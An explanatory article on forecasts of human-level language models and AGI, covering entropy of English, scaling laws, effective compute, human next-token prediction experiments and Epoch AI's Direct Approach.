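# Forecasts of human-level language models and of the time from them to general AI

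## The two milestones and the interval between them

Forecasters often divide human-level artificial intelligence (AI) into two milestones. The first is a human-level language model, a program that predicts and produces text and matches people on some stated test. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters also try to estimate the interval between the two, which might be short if AI systems can do the research that improves AI systems.

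The date of a milestone depends on the test used, so the test has to be stated each time. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* reports two experiments in which people were worse than relatively small models at guessing the next piece of a text, so by that test the first milestone has already been reached. Forecasters have mostly used harder tests, such as prediction error close to the lowest possible (the test behind a forecast of 2021) or text that a reader cannot tell from a person's.

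The first milestone might lead to the second because a model that matched people in text and code could do a good part of the work of building its successor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that people can express and evaluate most reasoning tasks in language. Machine learning research fits this premise unusually well, because researchers spend much of the day writing code, running it and reading the output. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists replicating published results, combining known techniques to solve a technical problem and optimizing AI systems among the core skills of AI research, and argues that models are getting good at them. When the research group Epoch AI asked AI researchers how far AI would automate their work, all of them talked mainly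 about software engineering, meaning implementation and debugging (*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*). The weak point of this argument is that a task that can be described in words may still need judgment that nobody has written down, and a model cannot learn that judgment from text alone.

### Language models, tokens and training

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. Kaplan and colleagues' collection of web pages held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens (about 1.4 per word), with a vocabulary of 50,257 distinct tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

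The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For text, the network does next-token prediction, and the training program compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. In post-training, developers refine the network, and may use specialized examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem.

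Older forecasts were based almost entirely on pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a trend in pre-training now captures less of the progress.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, and the unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues give a count that works on paper. Running one token through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for a training set of D tokens

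C ≈ 6ND.

Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The formula gives a training compute of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Entropy, loss and perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts by its surprise at what occurs. If the model gave an outcome probability p and that outcome occurs, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for one given a probability of one in a thousand.

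Entropy is the average surprise of a predictor who knows the true probabilities:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A flip of a fair coin has an average surprise of 1 bit, since heads and tails each have 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is more predictable. Heads has a surprise of 0.15 bits and tails 3.32 bits, so the average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

Cross-entropy is the average surprise of a predictor whose probabilities may be wrong. Here is how three people betting on the 90/10 coin would do.

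| Probability the predictor gives to heads | Cross-entropy (bits per flip) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% (correct) | 0.47 | 1.38 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 1.60 |

Too little confidence and too much both raise the cross-entropy, and no choice of probabilities can bring it below 0.47. Cross-entropy is always the entropy of the source plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. The true probabilities are unknown for text, so researchers take a sample that the model did not train on and average the negative log of the probability the model gave each token that occurs. This average is the cross-entropy loss, usually just called "the loss", and lower is better. English itself has some entropy because a writer can nearly always continue in more than one way, and this sets a minimum for any model's loss.

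Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 15.6 bits.

A model's loss or perplexity can be compared with an estimate for people, or for English itself, only if both use the same units and similar text. Kaplan and colleagues state the loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A loss of 3 nats per token is 4.3 bits per token, a perplexity of about 20. At 1.4 tokens per word, the same model has a loss of about 6.1 bits per word and a perplexity per word of about 70.

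### Scaling laws and effective compute

Loss became useful for forecasting because it falls so regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a formula for that fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α),

where L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute C increases. If one subtracts the floor and plots what is left against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall near a straight line with slope −α.

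Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor on the loss and found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, provided that the developer allocates the compute well and has enough data. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times (2²⁰) the compute. They saw no deviation from this trend at the largest scales they tried, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

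Researchers had more trouble settling how to divide a compute budget between a bigger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and clearly beat it on a wide range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the earlier error to extrapolating from training runs that ended while the models were still improving. The exponents in a scaling law therefore depend on how the experimenters trained their models. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and warns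 against reading it as a universal theorem. The law may not hold in a forecast that extends it far beyond the data.

A second gap lies between loss, which a scaling law predicts, and practical ability. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, concedes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) that how one translates into the other is an open question. It prefers to look directly at how test scores rise with compute.

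Effective compute accounts for both the amount of training compute and improvements in methods. It is the training compute that an older method would have needed for the same result. If a new method reaches a given loss with half the FLOP, each FLOP counts double. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing the budget was by itself equivalent to two to four times as much compute at the scale of the leading models of the time.

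To measure the overall rate, Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 models on standard texts from 2012 to 2023. They took the scaling law in its fuller form,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E for the floor and separate terms for the limits of model size and data. They then let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year, at a constant percentage rate. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The best fit was that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, so the yearly gain could be anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times. Their main model left out the floor E, which their data could not pin down. That made little difference to the rate, but it would matter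 a great deal to anyone trying to date the moment when a model reaches the floor.

80,000 Hours multiplies a fourfold yearly rise in training compute by a threefold gain from better algorithms and gets a twelvefold yearly rise in effective compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, that would lower the loss by about 12% a year. The multiplication assumes the two factors are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured algorithmic gain may come from larger training runs rather than steady discoveries, because new methods help mainly at large scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the algorithmic gains, and researchers (human or artificial) with plenty of ideas but no extra chips would make less progress than the historical rate would lead us to expect.

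Measuring effective compute also requires specifying which result must stay the same. Ho and colleagues used prediction loss and did not account for post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead combines scores from many tests into one scale of capability, and estimates how much capability would rise each year if training compute stayed fixed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own model uses effective compute, wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability is "increasingly fraught".

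### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached, and the quartiles are the corresponding years for 25% and 75%. The later quartile is usually further from the median than the earlier one, because a milestone can be delayed almost indefinitely but can only happen so soon.

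Company leaders expect AGI in the next few years, while other published forecasts run to well past the middle of the century. Even within one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the forecasts are spread widely. The median expert answers were a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These are the middle answers to each question, and individual experts can be decades apart. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

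The years the experts gave are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median expert said 80%. For a single person who held all these views, the chance of AGI by the median year would be 80% of 50%, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, which is reached about seven years after the median year, roughly halfway between the median and the upper quartile. Quoting the conditional median without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it was.

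Forecasts can also be conditional on the state of the world. The AI Futures Project gives its dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes futures in which, for example, a government slows development. Someone who agrees with the group about the technology but thinks such a slowdown is likely should expect later dates. The group admits that it was previously unclear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its members were assuming there would be none.

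Subtracting the median forecast for a human-level language model from the median forecast for AGI does not in general give the median interval between them. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely. In the first, the language model arrives after 1 year and AGI after 2. In the second, they arrive after 5 and 15 years, and in the third, after 6 and 8. The median is 5 years for the language model and 8 for AGI, a difference of 3 years. But the median interval is 2 years, and in the second future the actual interval is 10 years. Subtraction is less reliable still when the two dates come from different forecasters, who may have defined AGI differently or attached different conditions to their forecasts.

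## Dating a human-level model from falling prediction error

The simplest way to date a human-level language model uses only the loss. A forecaster estimates the entropy of English, which is the lowest loss any model could reach, and extends the trend in the best models' loss over time. The forecast is the date when the trend reaches the estimated entropy. "Human-level" then means predicting human text as well as possible, which is much harder than predicting it as well as a person does.

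### Estimating the entropy of English

The usual figure for the floor comes from Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon had a person guess a text one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. The person kept guessing until each letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the person got 79 right on the first guess.

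The list of guess counts contains the same information as the text. An identical twin of the guesser, given only the list, would make the same guesses in the same order and could rebuild the passage letter by letter. The list is easier to analyze than the text because it consists mostly of ones. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, Shannon showed that the entropy F per character lies between two limits:

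Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Guess counts put limits on the entropy of text but don't determine it. Suppose someone gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. If every letter had an 80% favorite and one alternative, the entropy would be 0.72 bits per letter, the upper limit. The same counts would result if 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were toss-ups between two letters, half of which the guesser got right the first time. The entropy would then be only 0.40 bits per letter, the lower limit.

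Shannon took the samples for his main experiment from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Given the 100 preceding letters, the guesser was right on the first guess 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon warned that the sampling error was considerable. He had also proved the lower limit only for an ideal guesser, although he judged from rough calculations that this did not matter. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* gives a somewhat higher range, 0.678 to 1.431 bits.

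Researchers usually report a model's result as perplexity per word, so the forecaster has to convert from bits per character. To do this, the forecaster multiplies the bits per character by the average number of characters in a word, then raises 2 to that power. Words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, average 5.6 characters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, had a perplexity of 20.5 on this collection.

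| | Bits per character | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's upper limit | 1.3 | 155 |
| GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank | 0.78 | 20.5 |
| Human-level mark from a 2017 experiment (described below) | 0.64 | 12 |
| Shannon's lower limit | 0.6 | 10 |

GPT-3's prediction error was far below the upper limit and less than 0.2 bits above the lower one, so human-level prediction looked close. But the target perplexity is sensitive to the lower limit. Raising that limit from 0.6 to 0.678 bits raises the target from about 10 to about 14.

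Prediction error may have no fixed floor. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) had four fairly small open models play Shannon's game and measured how the loss changed as the models saw more of the preceding text. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's limits. On web pages, the loss kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss did seem to level off. Shannon had anticipated that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the entropy further. The figure of 0.6 therefore applies to one biography with 100 letters of context, and a model that reads whole documents could get below it and still predict imperfectly.

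### Extending the trend

In 2021 a forecaster applied the method to eight standard texts used as benchmarks for language models, with data from a public website where researchers submit their results. A benchmark qualified if it had at least five record-setting papers, one of them from 2020 or later. The forecaster fitted a straight line to the record entropy over time and found when it crossed 0.6 bits per character. He ran this regression in two ways. The first used one point for each new record, at its publication date. The second used the best result so far at 14-day intervals, so a long wait between records counted as a lack of progress.

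| Benchmark | First regression | Second regression |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021 | September 2022 |
| Text8 | March 2022 | March 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | June 2022 | October 2024 |
| enwiki8 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | June 2022 | March 2025 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | July 2024 | September 2024 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Penn Treebank (characters) | November 2034 | April 2035 |

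The first regression has a median crossing date of June 2022 and a mean of December 2024. For the second, the dates in the table give a median of December 2024 and a mean of January 2026. The forecaster summarized these results as the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty.

The median is less reliable than a median of eight usually is. The first five benchmarks in the table consist of Wikipedia text, and three of them (Text8, enwiki8 and the Hutter Prize) use largely the same text. The other three consist of newspaper text. On the first regression, every Wikipedia benchmark crosses by June 2022, while the newspaper benchmarks cross in 2024, 2029 and 2034. The median therefore mostly reflects the Wikipedia benchmarks. The Penn Treebank dates differ by ten years depending on whether the model predicts words or characters.

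The forecaster acknowledged most of the weaknesses. He said the dates followed from taking the trend literally and were not his considered view. He used entropy values near Shannon's for all the texts instead of estimating each one. The submitted results were incomplete, and some of the recent ones arguably should not count because they came from models with extra training data. But he found that moving the floor anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits changed the final estimate by a few years at most, and he said he would be surprised if a better analysis moved it by more than 20 years.

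He also noted that a model at the floor would be superhuman, because its probabilities would all be correct and no person predicts text that well. He kept the strict standard anyway because the trend seemed to be approaching it at a roughly steady rate.

A straight line is a doubtful choice here because it eventually crosses any floor and then predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. Under a scaling law with a floor, the loss approaches the floor but never reaches it. The two give similar predictions while models are far from the floor, but the forecast is made near the floor, where the difference is decisive. Under a scaling law with no floor, the 12% yearly fall worked out earlier would take a model from 0.78 to 0.6 bits in about two years. If 0.6 is the floor, the model would never reach it.

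One of the dates can be checked against a 2021 question on the forecasting website Metaculus, which asked people to predict the best perplexity on WikiText-103 as of February 2023, counting only models without extra training data. The answer was 14.8. At 5.6 characters per word, that is 0.69 bits per character, still above the 0.6 that the two regressions had predicted for November 2021 and September 2022. The test is a little unfair because the forecaster's data included some models with extra training text. Still, progress on WikiText-103, the benchmark with the earliest date, was slower than the trend lines predicted.

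### Slower forecasts with other human-level marks

The perplexity of 12 in the first table comes from *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017). They took 400 sentences from newspapers, kept the first eight words of each and had 24 language models finish them. Then they mixed the results with the original sentences and recruited 288 people online to rate them from 0 (clearly not human) to 3 (clearly human). The score was the number of sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0. The original sentences scored 7.95, and the best model, with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51.

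Lower perplexity generally went with a higher score, so Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the points and extended it to a score of 7.95, which corresponded to a perplexity of 12. They concluded that language models needed about 10 to 20 more years of research, which would end between 2027 and 2037.

They saw some support for their result in Shannon's lower limit, which they put at 0.648 bits per character. With words of 5.5 characters, that gives a perplexity of 11.8, almost exactly their own figure. But Shannon's paper has 0.6, which gives 9.9, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The bigger problem is that they extrapolated from a perplexity of 33.6 to 12 with no models in between. The pattern was unreliable even at the edge of their data, where a model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, below another with a perplexity of 45.7. *Language Models Are Better than Humans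 at Next-Token Prediction* rejects the figure of 12 mainly because of this long extrapolation.

An estimate made in an online discussion in 2020 started from compute. It used a scaling law from the work on GPT-3,

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. The estimator assumed that human performance was about half that, 0.86, and solved for C. The answer was 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3. If GPT-3 cost about $5 million, such a model would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020. The estimator then supposed that the cost of a given level of performance would halve every 16 months, and it came down to $1 billion around 2038. Had the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, as they had been doing, the date would have been 2027, but the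 estimator thought that a little unlikely.

Most of the gap between 2022 and 2038 comes from the choice of human-level loss. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits. A token of web text averages four to five characters, so GPT-3's loss on that text was 0.50 to 0.62 bits per character, roughly human level by the standard of the 2021 forecast. The 2020 estimate put human performance at 0.25 to 0.31 bits per character, about half of Shannon's lower limit, based only on a guess that human loss was half of GPT-3's.

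The factor of two is easy to misapply because going from GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 to 12 nearly halves the perplexity but lowers the loss by only 18%. If the same scaling law held on the Penn Treebank, reaching 12 would take about 60 times GPT-3's compute, or roughly $300 million at 2020 prices. Someone who accepted 12 as the human level should therefore have expected a human-level model within a few years. The cost trend also matters, but less. With the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later measured, the 2020 estimate would have reached $1 billion around 2029.

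In September 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on when a language model would first produce roughly human-level output in a test. Thirty-six people made forecasts, with a median of June 5, 2024 and quartiles of May 2023 and February 2027. In November 2025 the question was still open and the median was still June 2024, 17 months earlier. A current forecast of something that has not happened cannot sensibly have a median in the past, so either many of the forecasters thought a model had already met the standard, or they had stopped updating their forecasts. In both cases the date is better read as a record of opinion from the early 2020s than as a current forecast.

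### How well people predict text

The forecasts so far base the human level on the entropy of English, ratings of sentences or a guess. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and two colleagues measured it directly in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*.

The first experiment was a website game in which players read a random piece of web text and guessed each next token before seeing the correct one. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every player. (Shannon's guesser got 80% of letters right, but letters are easier to guess because most come in the middle of a word the reader has partly seen.) Shlegeris and colleagues also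 cite an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, in which a group of 50 people got 28% right and GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, got 36%.

Predicting tokens puts people at a disadvantage, because nobody learns to read in fragments of words. The researchers left out cases where the correct token was invisible, such as a line break, and the website stopped players from entering anything that was not a token. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. It is unclear how much of the narrowing came from removing word fragments, since the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do. Because of the disadvantage from tokens, the claim that people predict worse than the very smallest models is less secure than the claim that they predict worse than models with a billion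 parameters or more.

Guessing the likeliest token is still not quite what models learn to do, which is to give every token a probability. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so the second experiment estimated them from comparisons. Each of 54 people saw a passage and two candidate tokens, one of which was the real continuation, and chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that it was the first. The answer gives the ratio r(x, y) of a person's probability for token x to the probability for the real token y. Since a person's probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of the real token is

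h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y),

with the sum taken over all tokens x, including y. If there were only three tokens and a person found y twice as likely as each of the others, the ratios would be 1, ½ and ½, and h(y) would be 1/2. To avoid asking about all 50,000 tokens, the researchers drew the alternatives from a small version of GPT-2, which tends to pick plausible ones, and weighted the answers to correct for how often it would pick each.

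People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of the language models, but the estimate is not very reliable. It is based on 1,640 comparisons at 120 places in the text and assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The method tends to make any predictor look better than it is, by up to about half a bit in the researchers' own checks. It also makes people look worse if they have a good sense of what comes next but are bad at stating probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude only that human perplexity is probably high and that they have no good way to measure it precisely.

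Critics objected that the comparison sets a model doing the one task it was built for against people doing an unfamiliar one. A superhuman Go program has beaten the best players from a large population, who trained for years, but no one has ever competed seriously at guessing tokens. People also have to read the text on a screen and turn a vague expectation into a deliberate choice, and the brain might predict language much better than people can report.

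Shlegeris and colleagues partly answer the point about practice. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and still got only 26% to 32% right. Five hours is far less training than a Go professional has, however, and the researchers grant that with enough practice some people might beat the smaller models. They think it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger ones. They also defend their choice of task, saying they wanted to compare people and models at what the models learn to do.

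Studies of reading provide evidence about what the brain predicts without being asked. People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times reveal something about their predictions. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews this research. Up to a point, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. From around 2022, researchers found the reverse with larger models, which readily predicted words that slowed human readers down.

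Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers train a model such as Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model can therefore probably predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in", while many readers probably can't. A model also has exact access to everything earlier in the text, so it can predict a repeated passage almost perfectly, which people cannot. Reading time is an indirect measure and depends on more than expectation, but it supports the same conclusion as the guessing game without requiring people to learn an unfamiliar task.

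### Prediction and writing

If people are this poor at predicting text, then models such as GPT-2 (2019) had already passed them when the 2021 forecast appeared. Yet GPT-2 wrote noticeably less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by the difference between predicting text and writing it. A predictor has to give sensible probabilities to every plausible continuation, including those that depend on a writer's habits or an obscure fact, while a writer needs only one good continuation. A model can reach a low loss by learning thousands of small regularities of style and spelling and still fail to sustain a coherent argument, because very few tokens depend on the argument.

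This limits what the 2021 extrapolation could predict. Its date was several years too late for when models would match people at prediction. It is also hard to check as a date for reaching the entropy of English, because the lowest achievable loss changes with the text and the length of the context. The extrapolation did predict that the loss would keep falling fast enough to close the remaining gap in a matter of years, and the result on WikiText-103 suggests that this was roughly right, if somewhat optimistic. The more cautious forecast by Shen and colleagues used ratings of output, which are closer to what people care about, but it relied on the same uncertain perplexity to convert those ratings into a date.

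Even a model whose prediction error has reached the floor might not be able to do research. The 2021 forecaster gave the example of a text that begins by announcing a proof that P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Most human texts that begin like this are by cranks or jokers, so a perfect predictor would continue with a bad proof, whether or not a good one exists. Post-training can push a model toward correct answers, but the loss on ordinary text does not measure how well this works.

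The forecaster later argued that a better test is whether a judge can tell a long piece of a model's text from a person's. He pointed out that a robot that learns tennis by imitating players reaches human level when it can play as well as they do, regardless of how well it predicts their next muscle movement. The Direct Approach, a later forecasting method, uses a model's loss to estimate how much text such a judge would need to tell the two apart.

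## Dating a human-level model from text that cannot be told from a person's

Matthew Barnett, who made the 2021 extrapolation, also developed the Direct Approach with Tamay Besiroglu. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) count a model as human-level at a task if an expert judge would need more text than the task involves to tell the model's writing from a person's. A model could pass this test before its prediction error, or loss, reached the floor. Epoch AI calls the method direct because it interprets the model's loss instead of comparing the model with something else, such as the human brain.

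The method assumes that a model nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as competent as the expert, because any lack of skill would eventually show up in the text and a judge could use it to identify the model. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to recognize. Very few games last that long, so the program presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, since a Go program can play better than anyone and still be easy to recognize. The compute needed to make a model indistinguishable from experts is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to make it as good as they are.

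### How much text the judge needs

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a text comes from a person or a model, and reads it one token at a time. At each token, the judge compares how likely a person was to write it with how likely the model was. If the probability is 2% for a person and 1% for the model, the token doubles the odds in favor of a person, which is ln 2 or 0.69 nats of evidence. The judge adds up the evidence from successive tokens. If a person wrote the text, some tokens will still favor the model, but the average evidence per token in favor of a person is the model's loss minus the entropy of the text. This difference is called the excess loss, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If it were zero, the judge could not tell the model's text from a person's.

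A judge who wants to be 90% confident stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 either way, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence. The evidence favors the correct answer nine times out of ten and the wrong one otherwise, so on average it favors the correct answer by 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. Dividing this by the excess loss gives the average number of tokens an ideal judge must read.

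If a coin lands heads 90% of the time but someone believes it lands heads 99% of the time, their predictions have a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits per flip, while the coin's entropy is 0.47 bits. The excess is 0.21 bits, or 0.14 nats, so a judge watching the real coin would need about 12 flips to reject the 99% theory with 90% confidence.

An ideal judge knows the exact probabilities that people and models give to every token, and no real judge does. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge gathers evidence more slowly than the ideal one by a constant factor, the slowdown. The judge might give every clue too little weight, or might weigh clues correctly but miss most of them. On average the two have the same effect. The number of tokens a human judge needs, which Barnett and Besiroglu call the model's k-performance, is then

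k = slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E),

where L is the model's loss and E the entropy of the text.

Unlike coin flips, tokens in a text depend on one another. To use the same formula, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout and that any long enough text is representative of the rest. They acknowledge that real language is neither and use the assumption as an approximation.

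### The compute for one scientific paper

Epoch AI considers the task of writing a scientific paper. The average paper has 8.4 pages, or 5,600 tokens at 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token. Epoch AI's median value for the slowdown is 53. The excess loss must therefore fall to 53 × 1.76 / 5,600, or about 0.017 nats per token.

The Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs, converts this into compute. As Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, quote them, the constants are A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with exponents that round to α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E cancels out, because only the excess loss matters. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when about 45% of the excess comes from the limited size of the model and 55% from the limited data. So the two terms must come down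 to about 0.0075 and 0.0091 nats:

406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.0075, which gives N ≈ 8.3 × 10¹³ parameters;

410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.0091, which gives D ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁶ tokens.

With C = 6ND, the training compute is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and has an excess loss of 0.25 nats by the same formula. An ideal judge could tell its text from a person's after about 7 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 380.

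Doubling the length of text that a model can sustain takes about 90 times the compute, so a modest change in the slowdown or the required length changes the compute needed by orders of magnitude.

| Change to the worked example | Compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| No change | 2 × 10³¹ |
| A = 306, as printed on Epoch AI's page | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| Constants as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
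| Slowdown of 10 | 1 × 10³⁶ |
| Slowdown of 290 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 21,000 tokens of text | 1 × 10³⁵ |

The value of 306 looks like a misprint for 406, but this makes little difference. The last row matters more. Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000, so the length required in the model behind its published dates is typically almost four papers.

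### Turning the requirement into dates

Epoch AI estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would bring about a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution if widely deployed. It expects that cheap automated research would do this, and takes a model's ability to write convincing papers as the sign that it can do research. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, these are not strictly dates for AGI.

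For each year, Epoch AI estimates how much effective compute the largest training run could use. It puts the cost of the largest run of 2023 at $61 million, which buys 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Spending then roughly triples each year (growth of 146% to 246%). Algorithms improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5 times) a year, the rate measured for computer vision, multiplied by an allowance for the difference between vision and transformative models. Chips also get faster and more specialized.

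A rough calculation helps explain the early dates. If spending triples and algorithms become 2.5 times better each year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 7.4 a year. Even without better chips, it would reach 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in about seven years, around 2030, when a single training run would cost about $120 billion.

Spending can't triple forever, so Epoch AI caps spending on the largest training run at somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the 2023 level. At the low end, growth in spending would stall before 2030. Epoch AI also caps algorithmic gains. If spending and algorithmic gains reach these caps before the compute requirement is met, the date can slip by decades, which gives the forecast its long tail.

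Epoch AI also adjusts the compute requirement in two ways. It lowers the probability that slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough, because training runs of about that size had not produced transformative AI. It also moves the whole distribution toward 10²⁵ FLOP, because the method gives an upper bound. This shift reduces the distance in orders of magnitude by two sevenths, which would cut the worked example's 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be too high by more than a few orders of magnitude, but the exact size of the cut is a judgment call.

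Epoch AI ran its model many times with different input values and reports a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median year is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. These figures have changed over time, and Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) gives the model's median as 2033 and the chance by 2100 as 79%.

None of these dates is the authors' considered view. Epoch AI presents the model as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation predicts. When Barnett introduced the method, he said the most likely outcome was that it would prove useless for forecasting, although he hoped it would be a better starting point than the existing models. A 2025 podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, describes Besiroglu as expecting AGI in 2045 or later, at least 16 years after the model's median.

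### The inputs from the poll

An internal poll at Epoch AI supplied values for the slowdown, the required length of text, the allowance for moving from computer vision to other models, the ceiling on algorithmic gains and the benefit of specialized chips. The trends in spending and hardware come from data. But no measurement was available for the slowdown or the length of text, which together determine the compute requirement once the scaling law is fixed.

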